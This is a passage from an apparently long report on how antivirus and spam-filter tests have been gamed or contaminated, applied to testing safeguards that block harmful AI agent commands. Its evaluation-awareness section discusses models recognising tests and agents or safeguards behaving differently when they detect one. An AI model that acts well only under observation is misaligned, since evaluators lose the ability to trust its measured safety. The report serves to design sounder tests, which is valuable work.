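Some of the 22 belonged to the same vendor, and vendors also licensed engines from each other, so one engine could produce several matching verdicts. Panda adds that a complete product might not have flagged the file on a customer's computer, because it also checks whitelists and digital certificates. Kaspersky, which had complained about copying months earlier, was the source of the Bredolab mistake and later removed the signature.

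In 2015 Reuters reported a more serious allegation from anonymous former Kaspersky employees that the company had gone on to trick rivals into flagging good files. SecurityWeek reported that Kaspersky denied this and said planted files had caused false alarms in its own products in 2012. The harmless-file experiments don't settle the dispute.

Vendors have a reasonable case for sharing verdicts. Panda describes tens of thousands of new malware variants arriving each day, and vendors could cover more of them by dividing the work than by all analysing the same files. A correct verdict from a rival also protects a customer better than no verdict. But sharing becomes a problem when someone counts copied verdicts as separate confirmations.

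Suppose each of three products wrongly flags 2% of harmless files. If their mistakes are independent, all three will flag 8 harmless files in a million (0.02³), but if two of them copy the third, all three will flag 20,000. The tester sees three matching verdicts on each of these files in both cases. A tester who relies on agreement to decide what counts as malware could therefore put harmless files into the test corpus and then mark down the products that correctly don't flag them.

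Copying also raises scores on older samples. Of the 22 engines that repeated Kaspersky's mistake, half did so within four weeks. In a test on month-old malware, a vendor that copies could therefore have almost as high a catch rate as one that does its own analysis, although the copying vendor's customers would be exposed until someone else had examined the file.

### What carries over to agent safeguards

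The catch rate of a safeguard built on a language model depends on many settings, including the model, its instructions, the information it sees and how readily it blocks. A builder might test the database safeguard with a large model that reviews every command, then make a smaller and cheaper model the default. The reason could be as ordinary as Qihoo's concern about slow computers, but the score would be for a safeguard that most customers don't have. For example, quoting the catch rate of auto mode's first stage as that of the full system would overstate the full system's rate by about ten points.

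The tester should record the full configuration, confirm that it is the deployed default and test again when it changes. If the safeguard runs on the builder's servers, the tester can't inspect it the way a laboratory can inspect a downloaded program. Testing through an ordinary customer account then gives some protection, because the builder can't easily treat that account differently from others.

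The dispute over Dr Solomon's scanner also suggests that testers should plant most test commands in separate sessions. A safeguard might become stricter after blocking several commands in one session, which could be sensible. But if a tester plants twenty database deletions in one session, the test will mostly measure the stricter behaviour, whereas a real agent may attempt only one deletion.

Agreement among safeguards needs the same caution as agreement among antivirus engines. Two safeguards are likely to share mistakes if they are built on the same model or if one was trained on the other's decisions. If both allow a deletion, the second decision adds little evidence that the deletion is safe. The tester should judge whether a seed is harmful by what its commands would do.

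Test recognition may be harder to rule out with a language model than it was with Tencent, because a model might recognise a test without anyone having intended it. Somebody had to put AV-TEST's file names into Tencent's product. A database called `test_prod_fake`, with three customers and no traffic, looks artificial. The safeguard may block its deletion because the scene resembles a safety test, which would inflate the catch rate, or allow it because losing fake data harms nobody, which would lower the rate.

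Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92. The models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

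Most concern about evaluation awareness is that an agent might behave well only when it detects signs of a test. Planting the harmful command avoids part of that problem, because the tester doesn't have to wait for the agent to attempt it. But a safeguard reads a record of the agent's work, much as the models in this study did, so it may be able to detect the same signs. The study asked models whether they were looking at a test, but did not measure whether signs of a test change a safeguard's decision to block a command.

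A tester can measure that with a version of AV-TEST's renaming check. Each planted deletion appears in two sessions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with realistic names, data and history. The command and the user's instructions are equivalent in both. If the safeguard catches 92 of 100 deletions in the artificial sessions and 78 in the realistic ones, the setting is affecting its decisions. Both settings should also include harmless actions as controls, because a safeguard that responds to signs of a test may block more of everything.

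## AMTSO: founding, rules and disputes

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a standards body for antivirus testing, was already seven years old when three laboratories caught Qihoo and Tencent in 2015. It writes rules for testers and vendors and runs a shared store of malware samples. Its current rules closely cover both cases, but it adopted the most specific of them only later, and its founders had a different problem in mind.

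### From Reykjavik to Bilbao

The idea for AMTSO came out of the Reykjavik workshop of May 2007, where researchers and testers agreed that the WildList no longer measured protection. According to Virus Bulletin's *New security software testing standards body formed* (2008), they discussed the idea again at two conferences later that year. In January 2008, Panda hosted more than 40 of them in Bilbao to agree on a charter. They announced the new body on 4 February in AMTSO's *Security Software Industry Takes First Steps Towards Forming Anti-malware Testing Standards Organization* (2008).

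The announcement gives the motive as an "increasing mismatch" between what anti-malware products did and how testers evaluated them. Tests that only scanned files, for example, gave products no credit for behavioural detection. In BetaNews' *Security companies forge an anti-malware standards organization*, Righard Zwienenberg of the vendor Norman complains that most tests had a different winner and did not describe their methods. The methods that were described, he says, were often outdated.

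The announcement contains no accusation that any vendor fitted its product to a test. The mismatch can make a product look worse than it is, because the test ignores its newer defences, whereas a corpus the vendor already knows makes it look better than it is. Tests built on old lists of files had both faults, and better methods could reduce both. A Kaspersky researcher on the committee drafting the guidelines wrote in Securelist's *Founding of AMTSO* that products might score lower in the new tests, and that this would not be a bad thing.

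### The principles, and the argument over new malware

AMTSO adopted its principles of testing on 31 October 2008 and amended them ten years later. The amended text has ten principles. Under them, a tester should publish how it chose its samples and where they came from. Everyone involved must act in good faith, and the text lists cheating in tests as its first example of bad faith.

The good-faith principle covers a vendor that deliberately makes its product recognise known samples or the test itself, but not one that overfits by honestly fixing whatever it missed last time. The disclosure rule lets a reader judge whether vendors could have had the samples, but a tester that discloses a well-known source may keep using it. The principles also don't limit how often a vendor can have its product scored.

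One AMTSO principle bars testers from creating new malware, because it might escape and harm the public. This makes overfitting harder to avoid, since writing a new sample is the surest way to get one that no vendor has seen. AMTSO's members had argued about this from the start, and its *Issues Involved in the "Creation" of Samples for Testing* (2016), first adopted in 2009, sets out both sides without choosing between them.

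Supporters of creating new malware for tests argue that vendors advertise protection against threats nobody has seen before, and that a tester can check this only with malware for which no signature exists. They also point out that testers get many samples from the vendors they test, which may favour the vendors that supplied them. Opponents reply that real malware is plentiful, with more than 45,000 new samples a day in 2009, and that invented samples may not resemble it. If the tester reports the samples that products missed, vendors may fill their databases with signatures for files that no customer will ever encounter.

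Repacking falls between the two and takes less work. A packer is a program that compresses or disguises another program's code without changing what it does. A tester with 1,000 samples and 10 packers can produce 10,000 files that no vendor has in its collection. Critics answer that the tester still has only 1,000 samples, because the copies of each one all do the same thing. Repacked samples can expose a product that recognises only the exact original file, but they can't show how the product would do against a new threat. The amended principles allow testers to alter existing malware for legitimate reasons.

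The main safety objection is much weaker for agent safeguards. An invented command to delete a test copy of a database can't spread to other people's computers, so testers can write as many new seeds as they like. The objection about realism remains, since an invented deletion may look nothing like the ones agents attempt.

### Advice on choosing samples

Dave Marcus of McAfee said in eWeek's *Anti Malware Testing Guidelines Important First Step* that the choice of samples probably caused more trouble in testing than almost anything else. AMTSO's *Sample Selection for Testing* (2016) describes the ideal source as one that provides fresh, varied and widespread malware collected independently of security vendors. This advice is not binding, but it addresses the recognition of known samples more directly than the principles do.

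AMTSO also explains how a test corpus can leak. Some products look files up on their vendor's servers, so a tester who scans the samples with one before the test may reveal them to the vendor. Uploading the samples to a multi-scanner service carries the same risk. A careful tester therefore has to check by other means that each sample works and is malicious.

No source of samples has every quality on AMTSO's list. AMTSO rates samples from a vendor as likely to be diverse but "highly unlikely" to be independent. Samples that testers collect themselves, for instance with decoy computers that attract attacks, are likely to be fresh and independent but unlikely to be diverse. A tester who avoids vendors' samples may therefore end up with a narrower corpus. If the corpus contains many variants of a few threats, a product's catch rate will depend heavily on how it handles those few.

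### What the protocol standard requires

AMTSO's members approved draft standards in May 2017. Its president, Dennis Batchelder, said they were meant to make testing open, transparent and fair (Global Security Mag, *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*). The members and board adopted the first full standard on 22 May 2018 (The Threat Report, 2018). Version 1.2, the *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (AMTSO, 2019), governs how testers and vendors behave and what they disclose. AMTSO states in it that following the rules does not assure accurate results.

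A tester who wants AMTSO to confirm that a public test complies must send vendors a plan between five business days and two months before the test starts. A vendor can then choose to become a "participant". It gains the right to check how the tester configured its product and to publish comments on the results. In return it has to tell the tester about certain features and differences in the product, including:

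- any feature designed to prevent accurate testing, or known to have that effect, such as one that treats files differently because of file names or folders that testers are known to use;
- any material difference between the tested product and the one that typical users get, apart from routine updates.

The second item targets what AMTSO calls a "Golden Sample", a version built to do especially well in tests and not distributed to ordinary users. This item would have required Qihoo to disclose its different default engines. The first item would have required Tencent to disclose its exceptions, even though its customers had the same version.

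In a 2016 conference paper, Zwienenberg, by then at ESET, and Luis Corrons of Panda described another problem with file names. Some testers name each malware file by its hash, and some products detected a file under that name but missed it under a normal one.

These rules address test recognition more fully than anything else AMTSO has written, but they have gaps. Only participants have to make the disclosures, and a test can comply even if no vendor participates. No tested vendor may change its product to affect the results, but this ban applies only while the vendor knows that a test is under way. Participants sign a statement that they have disclosed everything required, but a vendor willing to hide a list of file names may also be willing to sign falsely. Testers therefore still need to rename files and compare the tested copy of the product with a customer's copy.

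The standard's rules on known samples mostly cover equal treatment. Showing the samples in advance to only some vendors counts as unfair. Showing them to every vendor satisfies the rule, although every score may then be inflated. A tester who knows that a product was previously exposed to the samples should say so in the report, which helps readers but does not lower the score.

The standard doesn't limit repeated scoring either. AMTSO confirms compliance only for public tests, so a vendor could commission several private ones, choose the version that scored best and enter it in a public test. Testers are also encouraged to give vendors early results and enough detail to fix what their products missed. AMTSO advises testers to choose samples they can hand over for checking, or at least to provide good evidence about each one. Sharing this information is fair to vendors and may improve their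 products, but the samples are no longer new in the next round.

### The Real Time Threat List

AMTSO's store of samples, the Real Time Threat List (RTTL), shows how hard it is to share malware samples while keeping them new to vendors. When Zwienenberg (2013) presented the system, vendors submitted files and testers could download them at once. AMTSO's later *RTTL License Agreement* (2020) provides for a period when testers can have samples before vendors do. Testers may not share the data during that period, and nobody may pass it to an outside service that runs many scanners. AMTSO can expel a member who breaks the rules.

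According to AMTSO, the current system gives each tester its own daily quota of samples and opens them to wider access after 24 hours. A tester who uses the quota within that day can test products on samples that most vendors have not received through the list. After that, vendors can download the samples to keep their products up to date, as AMTSO intends. A vendor that trains a detection model on the feed will have those samples in its training data, so a tester who draws on the same feed a month later could run a contaminated test without anyone breaking a rule.

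Even on the first day, some vendors know some of the samples because they uploaded them. According to AMTSO's *The Real Time Threat List (RTTL)* (2025), the list receives about 75,000 samples a month, or roughly 2,500 a day, and a member has to upload at least 200 a day for full access. A vendor uploading that minimum would supply about 8% of an average day's samples.

AMTSO also reports that nearly 30% of new submissions appear on the list before they appear anywhere else. Someone had therefore already seen the other 70% or so, though not necessarily the vendor whose product is being tested. Suppose one vendor had seen all of that 70%, and its product caught 98% of known samples and 60% of new ones, as in the earlier example. The product would score 86.6%, about 27 points above its catch rate on new malware. A vendor that had seen fewer of the samples would have a smaller advantage. AMTSO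 (2025) attributes the 30% figure to its own members, and no outside party appears to have checked it.

About 90% of the samples can be considered malicious, so around 7,500 a month may not be. AMTSO generally does not review contributors' submissions, so the tester has to check the files before using them.

AMTSO opened the RTTL to contributions from outside its membership, including from computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with attacks. AMTSO presents this as a way to reach the whole industry through one system. Outside contributions also give testers samples that did not come from the vendors under test. AV-Comparatives' *Certification Tests* names the RTTL as the source of samples for the laboratory's certifications.

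### Cylance and the score of 100

The best-known criticism of shared samples came from Cylance, a vendor whose product Protect used machine learning to detect malware. *Lawyers, Malware and Money* (Low, 2017) reposts Sean Gallagher's Ars Technica investigation of the company. Chad Skipper of Cylance told Gallagher that anyone with a relationship to the well-known malware repositories "is going to score a 100 on the test", but that real attacks use malware nobody has seen before.

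Skipper had a point about access, but he overstated the result. Vendors had failed VB100 on samples they already held, so knowing the samples did not guarantee a perfect score. Not every laboratory relied on shared lists, either. NSS Labs, an American testing company, and the British laboratory MRG Effitas told Gallagher that they collected their own samples from the internet and gave them to vendors only after the test.

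Cylance instead repacked existing malware. In November 2016 it gave 48 files to a prospective customer, whose engineer found that Protect flagged all of them while rival products missed some. The engineer then found that seven of the files Protect had flagged weren't malware. Some were nearly empty shells, and others were samples that packing had broken.

By the engineer's count, Protect's perfect score consisted of 41 catches and 7 false positives. A rival that caught all 41 harmful files and correctly ignored the rest would have scored only 85%. The vendor had supplied a test that suited its product, which inflates a score just as fitting a product to a test does. Cylance said an engineer had included the files by mistake, but the customer was not convinced. Cylance also denied that Protect blocks files merely because they are packed, though a reseller acknowledged that the product was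 very good at detecting packers.

Cylance also paid AV-TEST to run a test to Cylance's specifications. In one part, which Skipper called the "holiday test", the laboratory kept products offline for five days and then tried new malware on them. In another, it switched off their filtering of dangerous web addresses. Protect did very well, but it used neither updates nor web address filtering, so removing them did not weaken it.

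AMTSO objected in a statement rejecting tests that turn off product features while claiming to compare products in real-world use. Sophos (2017), a rival of Cylance, published the statement and endorsed it. The objection is sound if the score is supposed to represent what customers get. But Skipper's five-day freeze was a reasonable way to measure the narrower matter of how well a product detects new malware without help from its vendor. A vendor can't add a signature for malware that appears after its last update.

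For a third part of the test, AV-TEST wrote 15 programs that simulated attacks by encrypting or stealing files, so no vendor could have seen them before. The sample was very small, however, and a product that catches 82% of such attacks would catch all 15 about one time in twenty.

### CrowdStrike, NSS Labs and the vendors' majority

The other dispute of early 2017 was about whether a vendor could stop a test. CrowdStrike withdrew from an NSS Labs test, revoked the laboratory's licence and asked a federal court to block publication of the results. CrowdStrike accused NSS Labs of using its software unlawfully and testing it improperly, and said it had not seen the results. The court refused to issue a restraining order.

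In parts of the test, NSS Labs had mixed legitimate downloads with the attacks as controls. Its chief executive, Vikram Phatak, told Gallagher that vendors were not used to tests in which they couldn't set the rules. If vendors could keep poor results from appearing, the published scores would be too high on average even if every test were sound. In its statement, AMTSO supported testers' right to test any available product, as long as they followed its draft standards.

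In September 2018, four months after AMTSO adopted its standard, NSS Labs filed an antitrust suit against AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. It alleged that they had conspired to restrict independent testing and that the standard was part of the scheme. The suit was dismissed in 2019 without a trial, so no court decided on the evidence whether the vendors had conspired.

Vendors' numbers in AMTSO support the complaint that they dominate it, even without a conspiracy. Of the 25 organisations named in the founding announcement, only AV-Comparatives and AV-TEST were independent testing laboratories, and nearly all the others sold security products. Of the 15 working group members listed in the 2019 standard, ten worked for antivirus vendors and two for testing laboratories. The group's former members include one person from NSS Labs and two from Cylance, one of them Skipper, so AMTSO's critics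 had at least taken part in the drafting.

In response, AMTSO can point to its standard, which lets testers include vendors that ask to be left out and bars testers from charging vendors extra for becoming participants. The standard also forbids participants from interfering with a tester's use of a legally obtained product. AMTSO promises to publicly defend compliant tests against accusations of improper behaviour.

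These rules make it hard to say that the standard gives vendors a veto. Their influence is easier to see in what they receive, including advance notice of tests, a right for participants to check the configuration, and evidence about what their products missed. Vendors need that evidence to show when a tester has made a mistake, but it also tells them what to fix before the next test, and the standard does not require testers to replace the samples.

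### AMTSO in 2025 and 2026

AMTSO also tried to replace the WildList with its ThreatList, which was open to vendors, testers and researchers outside the organisation. AMTSO said the ThreatList would fill the gap left when Verizon's ICSA unit ended the WildList. After trials in 2024 and 2025, AMTSO halted the project and planned to move its main features into the RTTL.

The RTTL remains in use, and AMTSO says that it now incorporates machine learning. This concerns how AMTSO handles malware and doesn't provide guidance on testing AI products. AMTSO's 2019 standard applies to products that claim to prevent, detect or remedy malware. A safeguard that stops a coding agent from running a malicious program might fit that definition, but one that stops the agent from deleting a production database with an ordinary command would not, because no malware is involved. A builder could still borrow the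 standard's rules on disclosure and on differences between the tested and deployed versions, but would have to add limits on reused seeds and repeated scoring.

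## Testing on samples the product has not seen

AMTSO's standard does not require testers to use new samples, but at least one laboratory was doing so before AMTSO existed. The laboratory stopped updating the products, then tested them on malware that appeared later. Testers have also used threats active on the internet during the test, or modified malware themselves. These methods make it harder for a vendor to prepare for a test, but each has weaknesses.

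### Freezing the product

In a retrospective test, the tester stops updating a product on a fixed date, collects malware that first appears after that date and runs the old version on it. The product can't rely on signatures written for these files, as in Cylance's five-day freeze.

Vendors scored much lower in these tests than they were used to. According to Internet News' *AV Vendors Flip Over CU's 'Dummy Viruses'*, AV-Comparatives had found by 2006 that most vendors' products caught about 98% of known viruses, while the best product at catching unknown ones, ESET's NOD32, caught 58%.

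For its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015*, AV-Comparatives stopped updating 12 products on 3 March 2015 and tested them offline on 1,463 samples that first appeared, and became widespread, shortly afterwards. The laboratory scanned the samples, then ran any that a product missed to see whether it would block them based on their behaviour. Bitdefender's product blocked 99%, ESET's 86%, Microsoft's 53% and ThreatTrack's 47%. In the laboratory's March 2026 test on malware at least a month old, every product scored above 99%, though those products also had updates and an internet connection.

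Emsisoft's score of 76% includes the half credit AV-Comparatives gave for samples where the product asked the user what to do. The product blocked 777 samples and asked about another 667. It would have stopped 99% of the samples if users had always chosen correctly and 53% if they had always chosen wrongly. Half credit would probably be too much for an agent safeguard that asks its user, since participants in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

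The retrospective test was optional, and AV-Comparatives ran it only if enough vendors signed up. A vendor that expected a poor result could stay out, so the published scores may be better than those of the market as a whole.

### Detection before and after the freeze

A retrospective test estimates the catch rate on new samples, *N* in the earlier formula. To measure how much known samples raise a score, the tester also needs the product's catch rate on older samples. Virus Bulletin's Reactive and Proactive (RAP) test, added to its VB100 reviews in February 2009, measures both rates.

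*VB RAP testing* (Hawes, 2009) describes the first version of the test. Virus Bulletin collected malware first seen in each of the three weeks before vendors had to submit their products, and in the week after. Most of the earlier samples came from daily collections that laboratories share, so a well-connected vendor should have had them at least as soon as Virus Bulletin did. Hawes expected detection to decline slightly over the first three weeks and more sharply in the fourth.

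By June 2017 the test used four five-day periods. Virus Bulletin published scores for 33 entries in that round, but three have only zeros, which look like missing data. The averages below cover the other 30 entries on the first of two test platforms.

| Samples | Average of 30 | TrustPort | Bitdefender | Panda Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildList | 99.99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6–10 days before the freeze | 88% | 98% | 93% | 73% |
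| 1–5 days before | 86% | 97% | 92% | 62% |
| 1–5 days after | 65% | 82% | 74% | 39% |
| 6–10 days after | 48% | 67% | 51% | 22% |

Average detection fell from about 87% on samples from the ten days before the freeze to about 57% on samples from the ten days after it. Several entries have nearly identical scores, probably because they license the same engine, which would give that engine extra weight in the average. Panda's free product earned the VB100 award with a perfect WildList score but caught fewer than a third of the samples from after the freeze.

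Known samples can't explain the whole 30-point drop. If they were the only cause, detection should have fallen at the freeze and then stayed level, but it fell another 17 points in the following days. The malware may have changed, or vendors may already have had some of the samples that Virus Bulletin collected just after the freeze. The high rate before the freeze also reflects some real protection, because a signature for a circulating virus protects customers who encounter it.

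Virus Bulletin's combined RAP score hides much of the drop because it gives twice as much weight to samples from before the freeze. Bitdefender scored 92.5% on those samples and 62.5% on the later ones, for a combined score of 82.5%. If the samples from before the freeze were all known and the later ones all new, the combined score would follow the formula above with *f* equal to two thirds, and the inflation would be 20 points.

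RAP, like VB100, scans files without running them. Grooten (2017) notes in *VB100 Comparative Review* that few signatures detected the WannaCry malware when it began spreading in May 2017, but that behaviour-based protection stopped it in many cases.

### Products that depend on the cloud

Many products look files up on their vendor's servers, in the cloud. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products* (2016) explains that a tester can freeze its copy of the product but not those servers. If the product can reach the servers during a retrospective test, it may get verdicts that the vendor added after the freeze. AV-Comparatives therefore kept products offline, and Virus Bulletin did the same for the second half of RAP under version 1.0 of its published rules.

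This puts a product at a disadvantage if it keeps much of its detection online. In March 2026 AV-Comparatives scanned the same samples with and without an internet connection:

| Product | Detected offline | Detected online |
|---|---|---|
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% |
| Quick Heal | 70.4% | 88.3% |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% |
| Bitdefender | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Losing cloud access may therefore explain much of Panda's drop in the 2017 RAP test. It is less likely to explain Bitdefender's 30-point drop, unless Bitdefender relied on the cloud much more in 2017 than it does now.

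In its 2015 report, AV-Comparatives called this objection to retrospective tests a "marketing excuse". It argued that cloud services mostly block files already known to be malicious and usually can't classify a completely new one. In the previous year's test, some vendors' cloud services took several weeks to cover all the samples. Many companies also disable the cloud connection.

These are good reasons to measure detection without the cloud, but the result doesn't measure the protection most customers get. If a vendor blacklists a file on Monday, a customer who encounters it on Tuesday is protected, but an offline test doesn't count that protection. A retrospective score is best read as an estimate of how the product handles malware nobody has analysed yet.

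According to AV-Comparatives, a few products may catch threats offline that they would miss online, because they may scan more aggressively without a connection. They may also raise more false alarms offline, because they can't check the vendor's online whitelist. The 2015 report took most of its false-alarm counts from an earlier test in which products were connected to the cloud, so those counts may be too low for the same products offline.

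### Live tests

In a live test, the tester keeps the product connected to the internet and exposes it to threats that are active there at the time. For its *Consumer Real-World Protection Test Factsheet Feb-Mar 2026* (2026), AV-Comparatives used malware hosted online and let every layer of protection respond, from blocking a web address to stopping a program after it starts. Products can download updates before each test case, according to AV-Comparatives' *How does the Real-World Protection Test differ from traditional static on-demand detection*.

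A live test reflects what customers experience much more closely than a frozen one does, but its samples may not be new to the vendor. If another customer encountered the same threat an hour earlier, the vendor's response to it counts towards the score, as it should if the test is meant to measure everyday protection.

The tester also has to run the products at the same time. AMTSO warns that vendors of products tested later get more time to discover a threat and add protection. Even simultaneous scans of a large collection can favour slower products, because their vendors have longer to update them. AMTSO therefore recommends testing each sample separately where possible. The tester can't repeat the test exactly, since a web address may deliver a different file the next time.

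Live tests are small because of all this work. AV-Comparatives used about 200 cases in its live test in February and March 2026, compared with 10,000 samples in its file-based test. A product that blocks 99% of such threats would have about a 13% chance of a perfect score on 200 independent cases (0.99²⁰⁰). AMTSO suggests running tests continuously over a long period, which also lets testers compare products that did not face identical threats.

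### What the vendor can see

A connected product may also send information about the test to its vendor. Corrons and Zwienenberg (2016) explain in *Anti-malware testing undercover* that a vendor could find out which computers a laboratory is using, what it is testing and when. The vendor could then change the settings for one licence key or range of internet addresses, add a detection during the test, or withhold some detections while the laboratory checks for false positives. This is easier if the laboratory runs the parts of its test in the same order every month.

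Corrons and Zwienenberg worked for vendors and knew what their products could collect, but they present these practices as risks and don't name a vendor that used them. Such cheating would be hard to detect. AV-TEST could expose Tencent's exceptions by renaming files, but renaming files would not reveal a vendor that recognised the laboratory's internet address.

A vendor can gain an advantage without changing anything for the test. Corrons and Zwienenberg describe a vendor that licenses its engine and cloud service to a rival. If the laboratory tests the rival first, the vendor can learn which samples the rival missed and add detection for them before its own product is tested.

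AMTSO advises testers to ask vendors what their products transmit, to record all the traffic and to decrypt it where necessary. The records can show which data left the laboratory, but not what the vendor did with it. AMTSO also says that testers may need to tell vendors about a test's design or timing, so that the vendors can keep full logs and prevent their unusual-activity filters from distorting the results. This may make the test more accurate, but a dishonest vendor could use the information to cheat.

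An agent safeguard that runs on its builder's servers poses the same problem. To score the safeguard, the tester has to send it the planted deletion, and the builder can keep a copy.

### Variants made by the tester

A tester who modifies malware gets samples that no vendor has seen and can still test a fully updated product. In 2006 Consumer Reports, an American magazine that tests consumer goods, did this with help from the consultancy Independent Security Evaluators. According to Virus Bulletin's *Test company creates malware* (2006), the magazine made 5,500 variants from six categories of known viruses and tested 12 antivirus products on them. The magazine said it wanted to test the products on "novel threats not identified on signature lists" (quoted in Dunn, 2006).

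Antivirus vendors condemned the test. In Internet News, Hawes and Igor Muttik of McAfee objected that viruses created for testing can escape and that real ones are plentiful. Both objections came up again later in AMTSO's debate, but neither has much bearing on whether the scores were accurate.

Other objections concerned the measurement. Consumer Reports said its variants were the kind people would most likely encounter in real life, but according to Sunbelt Blog's *McAfee sheds doubt on Consumer Reports review*, Muttik replied that the testers couldn't know this. Sunbelt, an anti-spyware vendor, asked on its blog in *More on ConsumerReportsGate and the state of testing* whether the modified viruses still worked.

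The Consumer Reports test may have given lower scores to the better products, but only if some of its variants were broken. Harley (2017) recalls signing a letter which said that simulated viruses invert the results by rewarding false alarms. The harmless files in the test that Cylance supplied had the same effect. An independent laboratory would have had to examine the Consumer Reports variants to find out whether any were broken.

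Evon Beckford of Consumers Union, the magazine's publisher, defended the test, telling Internet News that most virus writers, especially inexperienced ones, modify existing viruses. Peter Firstbrook, an analyst at Gartner, called the vendors' reaction "ridiculous". He said the vendors all did well on known viruses but complained when someone tested the predictive detection they advertised.

Beckford's argument makes it plausible that the variants resembled real malware, but doesn't prove it. The vendors could point to AV-Comparatives' retrospective tests, which had already exposed the same weakness using real malware. The main advantage of created variants is that the tester doesn't have to freeze the product or wait for new malware to appear.

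Consumer Reports tested anti-spyware products very differently in the same issue, using only Spycar, a tool that makes harmless changes such as replacing the browser's home page. Patrizio (2006), in *Vendors Cry Foul Over Anti-Spyware Tests*, reports that Spycar's own website said the tool alone was not enough to determine how good a product was.

Vendors also soon learn about a public tool. Corrons and Zwienenberg say that a vendor can easily write crude detections for the default attacks in Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit. The vendor's product can then get an excellent score for stopping exploits (attacks on flaws in software) but fail to stop other exploits. Criminals use Metasploit too, so a product should detect it, but a test that uses only Metasploit is weak evidence of how well the product stops other attacks.

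Tester-made attacks have since become part of regular testing. In its 2026 Advanced Threat Protection tests, AV-Comparatives used 15 targeted attacks. Five of them relied on a custom-built framework for controlling compromised computers, so vendors could not prepare for those simply by studying a public toolkit. With only 15 attacks, each one accounts for almost seven percentage points of a product's score.

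### Checking and disputing new samples

A new sample may turn out to be harmless or broken. Canto and colleagues examined 4,119 files that decoy computers had collected as malware and found that 1,045 were corrupted, mostly because the download had broken off. A product that caught every working sample and ignored every corrupted one would have scored only 75% on this collection. Most of the 36 antivirus engines they compared flagged many of the corrupted files, while a few flagged almost none. Canto and colleagues did not think either response was clearly wrong, since a warning might stop a user from downloading the file again.

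A planted database deletion needs a similar check. If the command contains a typo or the agent lacks permission to run it, a safeguard that lets the command through has allowed no damage.

The quickest way to check whether a sample is malware is to scan it with several antivirus engines and accept the majority's verdict. Virus Bulletin used this method under version 1.0 of its rules and examined doubtful files by hand. AMTSO warns that such scans are not a reliable or vendor-neutral check by themselves. They are especially risky with new malware, because few engines may detect it yet. A tester who discarded every file without a majority would remove some of the hardest samples and raise every product's catch rate.

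AV-Comparatives analyses samples in its own automated sandboxes, which are isolated systems where malware can run safely. *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* says that a detection on VirusTotal doesn't guarantee that a file meets the laboratory's definition of malware or will run on the test system. After a test on about 38,000 samples, AV-Comparatives let the 21 vendors review the samples their products had missed. Nine vendors responded and disputed 38 samples, and the laboratory accepted 25 of the disputes. It says all the disputed files did something suspicious and none was corrupted or clearly harmless.

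The accepted disputes did not affect the rankings, and 25 files are less than 0.1% of 38,000. In a live test with 200 cases, 25 would be an eighth. A small number of disputes doesn't prove that the other samples were sound, because vendors have little reason to challenge a sample they detected. AV-Comparatives says that vendors sometimes dispute files that are clearly malicious, so the laboratory has to investigate each claim.

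These checks take time, and new samples become better known in the meantime. AMTSO therefore recommends testing products on all available samples first, then checking the samples and counting only the valid ones.

### Why a fixed set goes stale

After one September test, AV-Comparatives sent vendors the malicious files they had missed. According to its *Vendors' reaction to undetected malware samples*, many vendors detected the entire test set 100 days later. Six others had added detection for only about 90% of their misses, but still detected between 99.2% and 99.9% of the old set. A vendor outside the test, which had not received its missed files, had also added detection for about 90% of them, so vendors would probably have come to detect much of the set even if AV-Comparatives had shared nothing.

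Canto and colleagues, who worked at Symantec, the research institute Eurecom and VirusTotal's operator Hispasec, concluded that it was almost impossible to build one corpus broad enough to represent all current malware. Such a corpus might have let testers avoid constantly replacing their samples. The researchers suspected that malware writers were mass-producing altered versions of their programs to avoid detection, which would help explain why VirusTotal was receiving a new malicious sample every six seconds.

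Many of those samples may have been the same program in different packaging, so a corpus would not necessarily go out of date as quickly as that rate suggests. But infections seemed to be spread more evenly over many malware families, where a few families had once caused most of the damage. A small selection could no longer represent the rest, which supports Canto and colleagues' conclusion that any fixed "representative" set will give artificial results.

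## Spam filters: public corpora, private corpora and live mail

A spam filter can do well on old test mail and badly on today's mail for two reasons. Its developers may have tuned it to the test mail, or spammers who know the filter may have adapted their mail to get past it. The second can happen even if the developers never tuned the filter for a test.

There is more evidence that spammers do this than that vendors do. Lynam (2009), in *Spam Filter Improvement Through Measurement*, writes that spammers tested their messages against SpamAssassin, a popular open-source filter. He gives no figures, but anyone could download the program and try a message on it before sending it in bulk. A study of six SpamAssassin releases, described below, found that many spamming techniques became rarer after the filter began checking for them.

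None of the spam studies discussed here documents a vendor fitting a commercial filter to a test, or anything like Tencent's list of file names. Lynam describes a milder case among researchers. A filter usually estimates how likely a message is to be spam and compares the estimate with a threshold. Zhang and colleagues compared several learning methods and adjusted that threshold to get the best result on the test data. Their best methods flagged no legitimate mail on SpamAssassin's public corpus, partly because the researchers had chosen the threshold to produce that result.

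Developers also published accuracy figures that their filters did not match on other people's mail. In February 2004 Bill Yerazunis, the developer of the filter CRM114, claimed one error in more than 6,000 messages. When Lynam ran CRM114 on another person's mail, it made 692 errors in 49,086 messages, or about one in 71. This gap could have arisen without any tuning for a test, because the mail was different from Yerazunis's and Lynam's run started with an empty memory and counted the mistakes CRM114 made while learning. But near the end of the run, CRM114 was still wrongly flagging about 2% of legitimate messages as spam.

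### How SpamAssassin set its scores

SpamAssassin checks each message against hundreds of handwritten rules. Each matching rule raises or lowers the message's score, and a score above 5.0 normally marks the message as spam. In Lynam's example, the words "free offer" add 1.0.

Choosing hundreds of scores by hand would be impractical, so the developers used a program. *Internet Level Spam Detection and SpamAssassin 2.50*, a set of slides by Sergeant, one of the lead developers, describes it as a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. The program starts with many candidate sets of scores and tests them on mail already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. It then alters and recombines the sets, keeps the better ones and repeats until the result is good enough. A printout from one run lists 1,015 rules and 7,011 messages. Over 300 rounds, the penalty for the best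 set's mistakes fell from about 2,179 to about 709.

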